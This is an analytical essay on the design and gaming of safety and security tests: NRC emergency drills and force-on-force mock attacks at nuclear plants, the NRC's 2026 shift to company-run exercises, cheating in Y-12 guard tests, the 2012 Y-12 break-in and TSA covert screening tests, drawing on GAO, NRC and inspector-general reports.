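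They also worried that a company could meet the target with one small team, coached through "dress rehearsals" before the scored drill. So they added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have recently taken part in a scored drill. Its Green band starts at 80 per cent, which some NRC inspectors thought too generous to mean anything. The two indicators are much better evidence together than either is alone, because at a plant that is Green on both, at least four in five key staff have recently taken part and the staff have collectively got at least nine in ten scored actions right.

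Staff at a plant that scores in the high nineties can reliably recognise a simulated emergency, report it and recommend what the public should do. These tasks must go right first in an accident, and the NRC chose them because they matter most to public safety. When the NRC compared the indicator with its existing view of 70 plants, the indicator generally identified those whose preparedness was deteriorating, so a sudden drop in a plant's score is worth taking seriously.

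Small differences between high scores mean little, and the score leaves out repairs, protection of workers and the evacuation itself. The score comes almost entirely from drills, and the staff usually know when they are in a drill. The company has to list the expected scoring opportunities for each graded exercise in the scenario package it sends to the NRC, so its exercise planners know which moments will count.

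### Weekdays, a few hours at a time

David Lochbaum, who wrote about reactor safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the graded exercises were valuable but too easy. In *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)*, Lochbaum (2016) pointed out that companies schedule them many months ahead, on weekdays during working hours, so their best people are available. The exercises nearly always finish within a few hours, so nobody has to hand over to a second shift.

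Lochbaum compared this with a routine test at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The operators had rehearsed it in a simulator two days earlier, and each had a colleague with a copy of the procedure to check every step. During the real test, an operator turned a switch the wrong way, and neither the checker nor a supervisor noticed. The operator then made the same mistake three more times. Reactor power rose by 8 per cent in a test that should not have changed it. Some of the people on duty had missed the rehearsal, and nobody had made a mistake during it, so the checkers had never had to catch one.

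Lochbaum's remedies were easy to carry out. Evaluators could sometimes remove one or two of the main participants and see how their deputies coped. They could delay people at the door to simulate a call-out in the middle of the night, or order a shift change three or four hours into the exercise.

A 2015 exercise at the Robinson plant in South Carolina provides some evidence of what longer exercises can reveal. It began in July as an ordinary graded exercise, then continued for two more days, with another two days in September. Players had to find temporary housing for evacuees, deal with contaminated farmland and plan a long recovery. *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness – Southern Exposure 2015* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that officials were confused about which costs the nuclear industry's liability insurance would cover and which FEMA would pay. The NRC found that its own communication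 with state officials needed work in the later phases. With more agencies taking part, coordination affected how quickly monitoring teams got into the field.

None of these problems could have appeared in an exercise that ended at the normal quitting time. But making the exercise realistic involved so many unfamiliar participants that details of the scenario leaked, and the planners had to revise it twice. Lochbaum wanted every plant owner and every affected state and local government to go through a similar exercise at least once a decade.

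In October 2010 the Japanese government held a large national drill that simulated a loss of cooling at the Hamaoka nuclear plant, and the prime minister took part. Five months later, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down over the following days. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the national drills did not account for severe accidents, or for a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster. It also found that the drills had lost substance as they grew, and had done little to help participants understand the emergency system.

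Like the Alaskan oil planners, the Japanese government had prepared for an accident its system could handle. Harder drills might not have changed the outcome, since the plant's defences could not stop the wave that caused much of the damage.

### Fewer inspections and more trust in performance

Companies have long wanted fewer graded exercises. Until the 1990s the NRC required each site to exercise its plan every year. In 1992 the Virginia Electric Power Company asked it to change this to every two years, arguing, according to the NRC, that the annual graded exercise was only one element among others. The company proposed to keep the exercise held every two years with state and local governments, and to give plants more freedom in how they kept up their skills in the year between (NRC staff paper, 1996). The NRC changed the rule in 1996.

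The companies' complaint about repetition has some merit. Most of them run far more drills than the NRC requires, and an inspector learns little from another daytime exercise on a familiar pattern. But the exercises may need to be varied rather than cut, since fewer exercises of the same kind would leave the same gaps. Lochbaum argues for keeping them because inspectors can read each procedure and interview each worker, but an exercise is the surest way to find out whether the separate tasks fit together.

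The latest changes mostly reduce inspection. In May 2025 President Trump directed the NRC by executive order to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." NRC staff sent the commissioners proposals that June, according to the agency's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* that in 2026 the commissioners approved revisions cutting the resources for safety inspections by about 38 per cent. A separate decision cut security inspections by about half and changed the mock attacks on plants.

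Plants will still hold a graded exercise every two years, but inspectors will now evaluate their other drills, emergency plan changes and the upkeep of their emergency programmes every two years instead of annually. If a company runs some of this work centrally for all its plants, inspectors need to review that work only once per inspection period. A white finding will no longer push a plant towards closer oversight if the company discovered the problem itself. The NRC meant this change to encourage companies to report their own faults, and it may well do so.

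These changes matter particularly for the drill score because companies mark their own drills. Each score covers two years, and the NRC's drill inspectors will now visit about once in that time. If a company's marking becomes slightly too lenient, the NRC will probably take longer to notice.

The NRC has become more willing to accept demonstrated performance in place of detailed requirements. Sullivan, Park and colleagues (2015), in a study for the NRC, proposed judging the communities around plants mainly by performance indicators. Regulators would examine a community's plans and training only if it could not show that it performed adequately. Since late 2023, the rule 10 CFR 50.160 has allowed developers of small modular reactors and other new designs to show through drills and exercises that their staff can carry out the necessary emergency functions, instead of meeting the sixteen planning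 standards one by one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, drafted measures for a programme of this kind in *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023). Under the first, staff would show that they can recognise an emergency and classify it correctly, with an assessment at the end of every quarter.

This approach has advantages over checking documents, as the Exxon Valdez spill showed. A developer with a small and unusual reactor may also have good reason to skip standards written for large ones. But the approach depends much more on the exercises. At an existing plant, a detailed plan, a long operating record and inspectors help make up for a badly designed drill. A new type of reactor will have little operating history, so if its developer also chooses easy scenarios, the regulator will have fewer ways to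 discover weaknesses in its emergency response.

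## Mock attacks on nuclear sites

Every three years, the guards at each American nuclear power plant defend it against mock attackers whose weapons fire blanks and laser beams. The attackers try to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor from melting and pretend to blow it up. The NRC calls this a force-on-force exercise. Unlike the emergency exercises at the same plants, it includes people who are trying to make the plant fail. It also seems to have a clear criterion, which is whether the attackers destroy the equipment. In April 2026 the NRC decided that the plants' owners would run these exercises themselves from 2029.

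### How a mock attack runs

An inspection starts from the design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. It specifies the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they may use. The NRC keeps the details secret, but its public regulations describe several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. The design basis threat does not include attacks from the air.

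Inspectors also need to know what the attackers would aim for. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause severe damage to the reactor core or drain the spent fuel pool. The attackers must destroy or disable the whole set, so the guards can prevent the simulated damage by protecting any one part of it.

According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors in 2025 began each inspection with a planning week at the plant. They toured the site, studied its defences and held tabletop drills using a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at weak points in the defences, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

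According to a background paper by NRC staff, the inspectors then give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, which writes a detailed plan of attack and rehearses it. The company prepares the timetable and the controllers' instructions, and it can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. Two weeks after the planning week, the inspectors return to watch the attacks. One guard force plays in the exercise while another protects the plant as usual. Laser sensors on the players register hits, and controllers supplied by the company follow the players and apply the rules.

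The attackers are not fully independent of the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two adversary teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and the military advisers supervise both.

In 2025 the NRC rated each exercise in one of four ways:

- **Effective:** the guards protected the target set by following the plant's approved strategy.
- **Marginal:** the guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers destroyed some of it first.
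- **Ineffective:** the attackers destroyed or disabled the whole target set.
- **Indeterminate:** something distorted the exercise so badly that nobody could judge the result.

An exercise can be indeterminate even if the guards stop the attackers. If the guards use tactics that are not in the plant's strategy or their training, the inspectors learn little about whether the strategy works.

### The tests of the 1990s

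The NRC's first programme of mock attacks ran from 1991 to 2001 and tested each plant about once every eight years. Edwin Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested by 1998, or 47 per cent, had failed to stop the attackers. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long campaigned for stricter tests.

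The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviews the reports on all 80 evaluations held up to September 2001, each of which could include several mock attacks. Its figures add up to 29 evaluations (36 per cent) in which the guards lost at least once. If this count and the one for the earlier evaluations are both right, the guards lost in only two of the last 23. Either the plants improved very quickly or the two counts use different definitions of failure.

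The plants had up to 12 months' notice, and many used it to strengthen their defences. According to the reports, 45 of them added guards, training or barriers for the test, and 10 of those (22 per cent) lost at least one exercise. Of the 35 that relied on the defences in their security plans, 19 (54 per cent) lost at least one.

The real gap may have been wider. An NRC official told the auditors that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plants' plans called for, 80 per cent more on average. Extra guards appear only 11 times in the reports. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations could have used the planned number, so at least seven plants in the group of 35 must have had extra guards. The comparison still can't prove that extra guards caused the better results, because the plants that prepared hardest may have been better run anyway.

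After the test, the owner could send the extra guards home. The NRC could enforce only what was in the security plan, so a pass was evidence about defences that might no longer exist a week later. The Department of Energy also gave its nuclear sites up to a year's notice, but it made them keep any improvements and sent inspectors back to check. (Its own tests had other problems, including cheating at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, which protesters later broke into.)

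GAO found other weaknesses:

- Off-duty guards and plant managers played the attackers, although nobody had trained them in offensive tactics and some had an interest in seeing the plant win.
- Most players carried rubber guns. In one exercise the controllers could not tell when anyone had fired or whom they had hit.
- The reports took 98 days on average to reach the plants, against a goal of 30 to 45.

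The attackers also never used everything the design basis threat allowed. The official in charge of the programme told GAO that a full-strength attack would have defeated too many plants and might have ended the programme. That risk gave those running the tests a strong reason to make them easier.

According to Lyman, the results of the mock attacks embarrassed the industry, which pressed the NRC to end the tests. The NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led them, filed a formal dissent. Other staff took their worries to the press, and the NRC restored the programme. The Nuclear Energy Institute then proposed that plants should run their own mock attacks while the NRC observed. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman thinks the NRC would have adopted the idea if the attacks of 11 September 2001 had not made weaker security politically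 unpopular.

Lyman praises the old programme's independence and says that the NRC provided the attackers, but GAO found that the plants supplied them. The NRC did choose the scenarios, which was probably the more important protection.

The NRC complained to Congress in October 2003 that the audit "misrepresents the current high level of security" at the plants. The NRC had a point about timing, because it had ordered many improvements since 2001. But GAO was examining how the NRC checked security, and the NRC had suspended the mock attacks and was running only a pilot programme in their place.

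### Harder tests after 2001

In 2005 Congress made the mock attacks a legal requirement. The NRC must conduct security evaluations, including force-on-force exercises, at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable. The NRC must also reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results, to the extent it judges "necessary and appropriate".

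By then the NRC had restarted the programme with a larger design basis threat, trained attackers and laser equipment. For *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), GAO staff watched three of the new inspections at two sites. They thought the tests were much better than the old ones, but called one plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". That site had cameras, bullet-resistant posts and barriers of concrete and boulders, but attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two.

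Even then, it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" the attackers before they reached the targets, because the laser equipment had faults and some of the controllers were volunteers from the plant with no background in security. The guards also knew how many attackers the design basis threat allowed, whereas in a real attack they would not know how many people were coming. In two exercises, some guards mistakenly left their outside posts once they had accounted for that number, including posts covering a hole that the attackers had made in the perimeter.

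The NRC made the company install more equipment before the inspectors left and ordered a second inspection. The company told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security in the next six months. It raised guard posts, demolished buildings that could hide attackers and put more guards inside to fix faults the exercise had exposed. The site passed the second inspection.

GAO also thought that guards could predict too much. The attacks followed the same pattern of day and night exercises, and usually started soon after the agreed period opened. During a safety check at one plant, an employee made gestures that might have told the guards which targets the attackers would choose. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack. If that happened at the outer fence, inspectors learned nothing about the defences inside. The Nuclear Energy Institute agreed that this was a weakness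 and suggested letting the attackers continue, to test each layer of defence.

A harder problem was the design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attack that plants must be able to stop. NRC specialists dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected, though NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the specialists had recommended including because they thought terrorists could plausibly use them. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable to ask of private guards, but wanted them to state their criteria. A plant that passes the exercises has shown that it can stop the kind of attack the NRC describes, and that description depends partly on what the industry can afford.

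### Sites that had passed before

In 2025 the NRC held 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium. They should have included 36 exercises, but bad weather cancelled two and a government shutdown cancelled one. Of the other 33, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.7 to 20 per cent, assuming independent trials as the earlier bounds did. One year's results are therefore consistent with either an industry that almost always stops the attackers or one that loses a fifth of the time. If the marginal exercise counts as a failure, the rate is 9 per cent and the interval is about 2 to 24 per cent.

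Results from several years are more informative than results from one. The NRC rated eight exercises ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. If each year had as many exercises as 2025, the failure rate was about 3 per cent, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. The pandemic disrupted some inspections, so the true rate may be a little higher.

The industry has almost certainly improved since the 1990s, because guards now lose less often even though the tests are harder. The older figures count evaluations in which the guards lost at least once, so they should be compared with the share of inspections that included a loss. If the two ineffective exercises of 2025 were at different sites, the guards lost in 11 per cent of inspections, compared with 36 per cent of evaluations in the old programme. Lyman accepts that security has improved but says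 that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year.

The NRC completed its seventh three-year cycle of mock attacks on nuclear plants in 2025, and companies also run their own every year. Yet NRC staff wrote in their background paper that inspectors still find faults "despite multiple previous inspections", and that the exercises reveal weaknesses inspectors could not easily find by reading the security plans.

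A site that had passed every exercise since 2004 would have at most about 17 passes, because an inspection normally included three exercises until 2014 and two after that. By the formula for runs of passes, its failure rate could still be as high as 16 per cent. That figure assumes the site did not change in two decades. Inspectors choose scenarios to exploit weak points, so a team that stopped an attack through the main gate in 2019 may not stop one through the cooling-water intake in 2025.

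Outsiders can't tell whether the same few sites keep failing, because the NRC doesn't publish results by site. They also can't learn much from the penalties, because all eight ineffective exercises led to Green findings, the NRC's lowest grade of severity. A plant whose guards failed to prevent a simulated meltdown therefore received the same grade as one with a minor paperwork fault.

### The decision of 2026

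By the start of 2026 the NRC had reduced its role. In each three-year cycle it would run one mock attack at each plant and closely observe another that the company ran. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC to stop running mock attacks at operating plants altogether.

In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which went to the commissioners in February, NRC staff instead proposed two NRC exercises in a single visit. They argued that one exercise can end quickly, test only a narrow line of attack and leave most of the guards with nothing to do. If something went wrong with it, the inspectors would have to come back.

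The commissioners went further than their staff. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) dates their vote to 3 April. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum recording the decision, the NRC will run one exercise and inspect one company-run exercise at each plant in the 2026–2028 cycle. After that, it will only observe a single company-run exercise. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

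#### Cost and control

The NRC staff estimated that the time its inspectors spend on routine security inspection at each plant would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. A force-on-force inspection, which now takes them about 393 hours, would take 144 to 208 even with two exercises.

Most of the saving in inspectors' time doesn't depend on who writes the scenarios. An inspection would take 208 hours if the NRC kept writing them and 144 if the company wrote them for the NRC to approve. The difference is 64 hours at each plant every three years, or about eight working days for one person. Dropping the second exercise would save another 32 hours. These savings are small compared with the cost of defending a nuclear plant, though they leave out what the companies spend on preparing for the NRC's visits.

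A better argument for company involvement is that the companies know their plants. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told the American Nuclear Society's magazine, Nuclear News, that this knowledge would make the scenarios more realistic and that the NRC would still choose the target (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The staff also pointed out that companies already write the scenarios for their graded emergency exercises, with NRC review.

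Mock attacks are only partly comparable to emergency exercises. A company that writes an accident scenario has to imagine a failure such as a broken pump, but a company that writes a mock attack has to look for the best way to defeat its own guards. Its security managers may know exactly where the defences are weakest, but they may also have to explain a defeat to their superiors.

The staff also planned to cap the difficulty of each attack, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. They planned to stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings, and to assess them by other means. Both changes had a reason, since an unrealistic fight produces a meaningless result. But each change removes some ways for the attackers to win, so a higher success rate for the guards after 2026 would be weak evidence that they had improved.

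#### An end to winning and losing

The NRC will also stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective. Under the staff's proposal, a defeat will no longer count as a violation in itself, although the company must still correct the faults that led to it. The staff said that time-outs and simulations can distort results, and that the ratings had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and caused disputes over scenarios. Groom expects both sides to think more about what they can learn.

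Exercise planners make the same argument for a "no-fault environment", and it may be right about the guards. But the ratings are also the only public evidence of how often the guards lose. The staff noted that the annual report to Congress would have to change because there would be no formal outcomes to report. The change would save them about two hours of paperwork per case.

The NRC could keep both advantages by recording plainly whether the attackers destroyed the target set and attaching no penalty to the answer.

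#### The objection from Lyman

Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), calls the planned replacement a "stage-managed event" and compares it to professional wrestling. Lyman argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they test themselves, and that this violates the 2005 law.

The staff's own paper supports much of the first point. It lists three protections against conflicts of interest in NRC-run exercises: supervised adversary teams, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. None of them applies when the NRC observes a company's own exercise. When the staff earlier looked into using the companies' laser equipment, they found it varied too much in safety and capability. The commissioners have told the staff to address any problems from giving up the NRC's equipment and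 adversary teams, but nobody has yet said how.

The legal argument is less certain. Lyman can point to the words "shall conduct", which don't naturally describe watching someone else's exercise. The NRC can reply that observing and judging the exercise is an evaluation, and that Congress left the agency to decide which protections were necessary. Much will depend on the plan due in 2028. If NRC staff still choose the target and approve the attack, as Groom suggested, the exercise will be more than the show Lyman expects.

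The NRC (2026) then proposed on 23 June to rewrite its security rules, replacing many detailed requirements with performance standards. Companies could choose new technology and tactics as long as their defences worked. Lyman objects that the proposal also redefines "radiological sabotage", so that attackers could cause a meltdown as bad as Three Mile Island without committing it, provided the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits.

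Judging plants by performance would make exercise results more important, as with the NRC's rule for new reactor designs, and the NRC would give up its own mock attacks at the same time.

### Would companies find fewer faults?

GAO found that none of the 104 reactors reported a security problem in its quarterly self-assessments in 2001, 2002 or the first half of 2003. In 2000 and 2001, NRC inspectors recorded 72 violations, including a guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour. But the companies had to report only the most serious problems, and the NRC had classed these 72 as minor, so the comparison doesn't prove that the companies were hiding anything.

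The 2026 to 2028 cycle offers a much better test, because each plant should face one mock attack run by the NRC and one run by its owner. Inspectors could compare the two at the same plant, with roughly the same guards and defences.

Defeats are too rare for a count of them to show whether guards do worse in the NRC's exercises than in the companies' own. Suppose the guards lose 6 per cent of the NRC's exercises and 2 per cent of the companies'. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the NRC would need about 375 exercises of each kind. At around 18 plants a year, that would take about 20 years.

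Inspectors would learn faster by recording details that vary in every exercise, such as how long the guards took to detect the attack, how many attackers got inside the perimeter, how much of the target set the attackers destroyed and how many faults the exercise revealed. They could also compare the company's list of faults with their own. If the companies' exercises consistently had fewer intrusions and shorter lists of faults than the inspectors' exercises at the same plants, the companies' exercises were probably easier. If the lists were just as long, Lyman's objection would be much weaker.

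The NRC would need to start recording these details now, in the same way for both kinds of exercise. Its timetable is also awkward because the staff must submit their plan six months before the cycle ends.

The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly. From 2029, inspectors would have to detect such a decline from exercises that the companies run, without ratings to compare. The NRC could solve this problem by continuing to run its own mock attacks at a few plants a year, chosen at random. If those attacks kept revealing faults that the companies' exercises had missed, the NRC would know that the companies' exercises were too easy.

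## How tests come to be rigged or scripted

In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes uranium parts for American nuclear weapons, defeated all four mock attacks staged in one day. Planners had expected them to lose two decisively, based on computer simulations. Each live test cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the planners simulated most attacks and staged only a few with real guards. After the four wins, the site's federal manager suspected a leak and asked the Energy Department's inspector general to investigate.

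*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2004) reports that two of the guards had watched computer simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both said this had not affected what they did. But when the investigators watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack had begun. The computer's prediction may have been wrong and the guards may have won honestly, but the test can no longer show whether they did.

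The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, but none had documents to support their accounts. Two employees of Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, denied leaking anything. They said that Wackenhut trained its guards hardest at the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a guard who didn't know the reason might suspect a leak. That could explain some of the well-aimed training, but not the testimony that managers told guards the exact number of attackers about three weeks before one exercise.

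### Eight ways to spoil a test

Anyone who knows the date of a test can prepare for it. Witnesses at Oak Ridge said that managers armed staff who normally cover for absent colleagues and kept them on stand-by, which could add six or seven defenders to a shift. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010, held its drills at the same time each week. Airport screeners have also received warnings of covert tests, in which undercover testers try to get fake bombs or guns past them. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2009) investigated an email headed "Notice of Possible Security Test" from the operations office of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at American airports. The head of the TSA replied that airport police had spread the warning, Defense Daily reported.

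Knowing the scenario helps guards more than knowing the date. The Oak Ridge witnesses said that guards had learned which building and wall the attackers would hit, what their target was and whether they would stage a diversion. Guards then parked trucks to use as cover, and sometimes agreed on a plan that differed from the site's official one. In those cases, a win was not evidence that the official plan worked.

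Managers can also pick who takes the test. Witnesses said that managers had replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones. In 2005 GAO found that the Energy Department set no standard for individual guards' participation in mock attacks and did not require sites to track it. An inspector might therefore have had no record of whether the same strong team took part every time.

Controllers or other staff who know about a test may help the players. From August 2003 to May 2004, control-room staff at San Francisco airport followed undercover testers on cameras and on foot, and told checkpoint staff what the testers looked like and when they would arrive. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) traces the practice to a month in 2003 when a real security breach emptied the largest terminal, at an estimated cost of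 $800,000, and journalists then ran their own tests. TSA managers said they had never ordered anyone to describe the testers, but the screening contractor's staff produced evidence that one manager had. The practice stopped after a control-room employee refused to take part.

Evaluators may depend on the people they evaluate. Wackenhut helped to plan the tests that its own guards took, and part of its pay depended on how the Department of Energy judged its performance. At the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, the contractor gave its own physical security a passing rating, and the federal managers on site agreed. The department's independent inspectors ran tests in 2008 and gave the guards the lowest possible rating, according to the chairman of the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013).

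Pauses during a test let information spread. During the June 2003 test, guards who had fought the first attack passed on the order of the remaining targets before the next attack began. The TSA's headquarters inspectors avoid this by testing several checkpoints at once and then leaving the airport.

Scoring can be lenient because participants cheat or because the standard is weak. Oak Ridge witnesses said that guards had made themselves impossible to "kill" by reversing the batteries in their laser gear or smearing its sensors with mud or Vaseline. New equipment bought in 2000 kept records that could expose some tampering, but nobody had used them to check the two tests that the investigators reviewed. Y-12 officials later applied a weak standard when they tested security devices, checking only that a signal was coming through, not whether every feature worked.

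Finally, an organisation can record its faults without fixing them, as many do after tabletop exercises. TSA inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities from their covert tests to a new agency-wide process for fixing them. By September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). For some, it had taken up to seven months to tell anyone to start work.

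### The break-in of July 2012

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around the building at Y-12 that stores highly enriched uranium. They hung banners, splashed blood on the building and hit its wall with a hammer. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what the guards did:

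- They knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody went promptly to look.
- One guard searched with a movable camera. It showed the intruders, and the guard missed them.
- Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work.
- The first officer to arrive took a phone call in the patrol car and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

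A fixed camera covering the spot where the intruders got in had been broken for about six months. Technicians repaired it quickly after the break-in. Glenn Podonsky, the department's chief inspector, told Congress that one of the two faulty cameras had only needed someone to reset a tripped switch.

Since 2010, Y-12's federal overseers had been reporting that its security systems worked as intended, but they based their reports on the contractors' self-assessments. In 2011 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons sites, rated Y-12's security "excellent" and "good", although the site had not held a full mock attack since 2009, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A separate review in May 2012 found that the site would very probably detect intruders, but it covered only the alarms, which did go off on the night of the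 break-in.

A month after the break-in at Y-12, an inspector who had come to test the guards' knowledge found a copy of the next day's exam, with the answers, in a guard supervisor's patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) reports that the inspectors had emailed the exam to the site's main contractor to check its accuracy. The contractor sent it to the guard company, where an officer passed it to the shift captains as a study aid. Everyone involved denied meaning to cheat, but the investigators found this hard to believe because the document was clearly labelled as a test.

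Nobody has shown that the rigged tests in 2003 led to the break-in in 2012. Nine years had passed, and many of the guards had probably changed. The 2003 test simulated an armed assault, whereas the guards in 2012 failed to notice and stop three unarmed people. A camera also broke in 2012, and even an honest test in 2003 could not have detected that.

The stronger link is that the same weakness in the testing remained. In 2004 the investigators asked the department to reconsider letting one contractor both plan and take a test, but in 2012 contractors were still checking an exam on their own work. There is also evidence that honest testing would have helped. In 2008 Podonsky's inspectors found serious problems at Y-12, partly through mock attacks. Managers dealt with them in 2009, but Podonsky believed that security then slipped again and that lasting fixes might have prevented the break-in.

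### Undercover tests at airports

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas et al., June 2015) reported that Homeland Security investigators had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). If the 70 attempts were independent, the screeners' true detection rate was probably between 1 and 12 per cent.

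One objection is that the testers were unrealistically good. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, called such testers "super terrorists" because of what they knew about the agency's procedures, International Business Times reported. But the department's inspector general told Congress that the auditors in the 2015 tests had no specialised background or training, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. Both points have some force, since the testers may have had inside knowledge but had none of the practice that a determined attacker might put in.

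The TSA has evidence of how much a scripted test can inflate screeners' scores, because two groups ran the same tests. At 40 airports, screeners did worse when an outside contractor tested them than when local TSA staff did. The agency then set up a headquarters team to repeat some of the local tests. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. At passenger checkpoints, screeners caught fewer items in the headquarters tests in all three six-month periods, and the gap was wider than the TSA allows. For checked baggage, the gap was within the TSA's limit.

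Screeners passed every local test that GAO's auditors watched and failed many of the headquarters ones. The auditors found some of the reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised the bag because the testers used the same one every time. Recognition may not explain the whole gap, since about 80 local teams built their own fake bombs and some may have been easier to spot. The size of the gap is classified, so there is still no published figure to replace the false-pass rate assumed earlier for scripted tests.

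The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) called the results of its four rounds of covert tests since 2014 persistent and troubling, and its *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) found weaknesses in screeners' performance. Without published detection rates, outsiders cannot tell whether screeners have improved since 2015.

### What the remedies cost

After the break-in at Y-12, the Energy Department ordered tests with short notice or none. These make it much harder to arrange stand-by guards or well-placed trucks, but they can be dangerous where guards carry live weapons. The department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, testified that sharpshooters at Y-12 might have fired on the protesters if they had had a clear view. An unannounced mock attacker would run the same risk. Wackenhut had adopted a safer but partial measure in the early 2000s, in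 which managers take a "snapshot" of where every guard is at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions. This keeps extra guards out of the exercise but doesn't stop targets from being leaked.

Surprise tests also tire people. In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General found Oak Ridge guards working more than the 60-hour weekly safety limit, and some had signed for refresher training they never received. Frequent tests could also make guards less alert. Animals set off so many false alarms at Y-12 that Friedman thought the guards had become numb to them, and guards who face constant surprise tests may start to assume that every alarm is a test. A few tests a year at random times would probably be better than many.

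Independent testers often know less about the work than the people they test. Inspectors said they sent the 2012 exam to a contractor because federal staff on site often knew too little about guard work to check it. Insiders may also have to review plans for live exercises for safety. After the exam leaked, the inspectors blocked the forwarding of emails containing exams and, at least once, checked the questions in person. A stronger protection would be to have the contractor review 20 scenarios, with four drawn by lot on the morning of the test. Even if the scenarios leaked, guards who prepared for all 20 would be getting useful training. The NRC's 2026 decision to let plant owners run their own mock attacks instead gives insiders more control over the test.

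Publishing results puts pressure on managers. The leaked 2015 figure led the TSA to retrain screeners, and passengers waited in longer lines. But a detailed account of what got through would help attackers. Secrecy can also do harm. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding from a recent covert test to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. The TSA was responsible for fixing the problem but could not read about it, and its formal response was months overdue. Agencies could publish how often testers got through while keeping the methods secret, though even that rate would give an attacker some idea of the odds.

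Regulators can also score how well an organisation corrects its faults. This would have caught the TSA's nine unresolved vulnerabilities, but it gives managers a reason to mark faults as fixed without fixing them, or to record only easy ones. Corrections can miss the cause. When TSA screeners failed a test, the headquarters testers GAO interviewed chose one of three standard explanations by default once they had ruled out the other two. A fault should count as corrected only after someone independent has tested the repair, and again a year or two later. Y-12's 2009 repairs would have passed the first test and perhaps failed the second. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) was still finding shortcomings in the site's new security system three years after the break-in.

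### Should failing a test have consequences?

The worry that scoring makes people hide weaknesses is greatest where failing a test can mean losing money or a licence. The guards at Y-12 were under intense scrutiny when the exam leaked in 2012. Without consequences, however, an organisation may have little reason to fix its faults. Until at least 2016, TSA headquarters neither required airport directors to carry out the recommendations that followed covert tests nor checked whether they had. Zenko thinks a test whose results are ignored can be far worse than no test.

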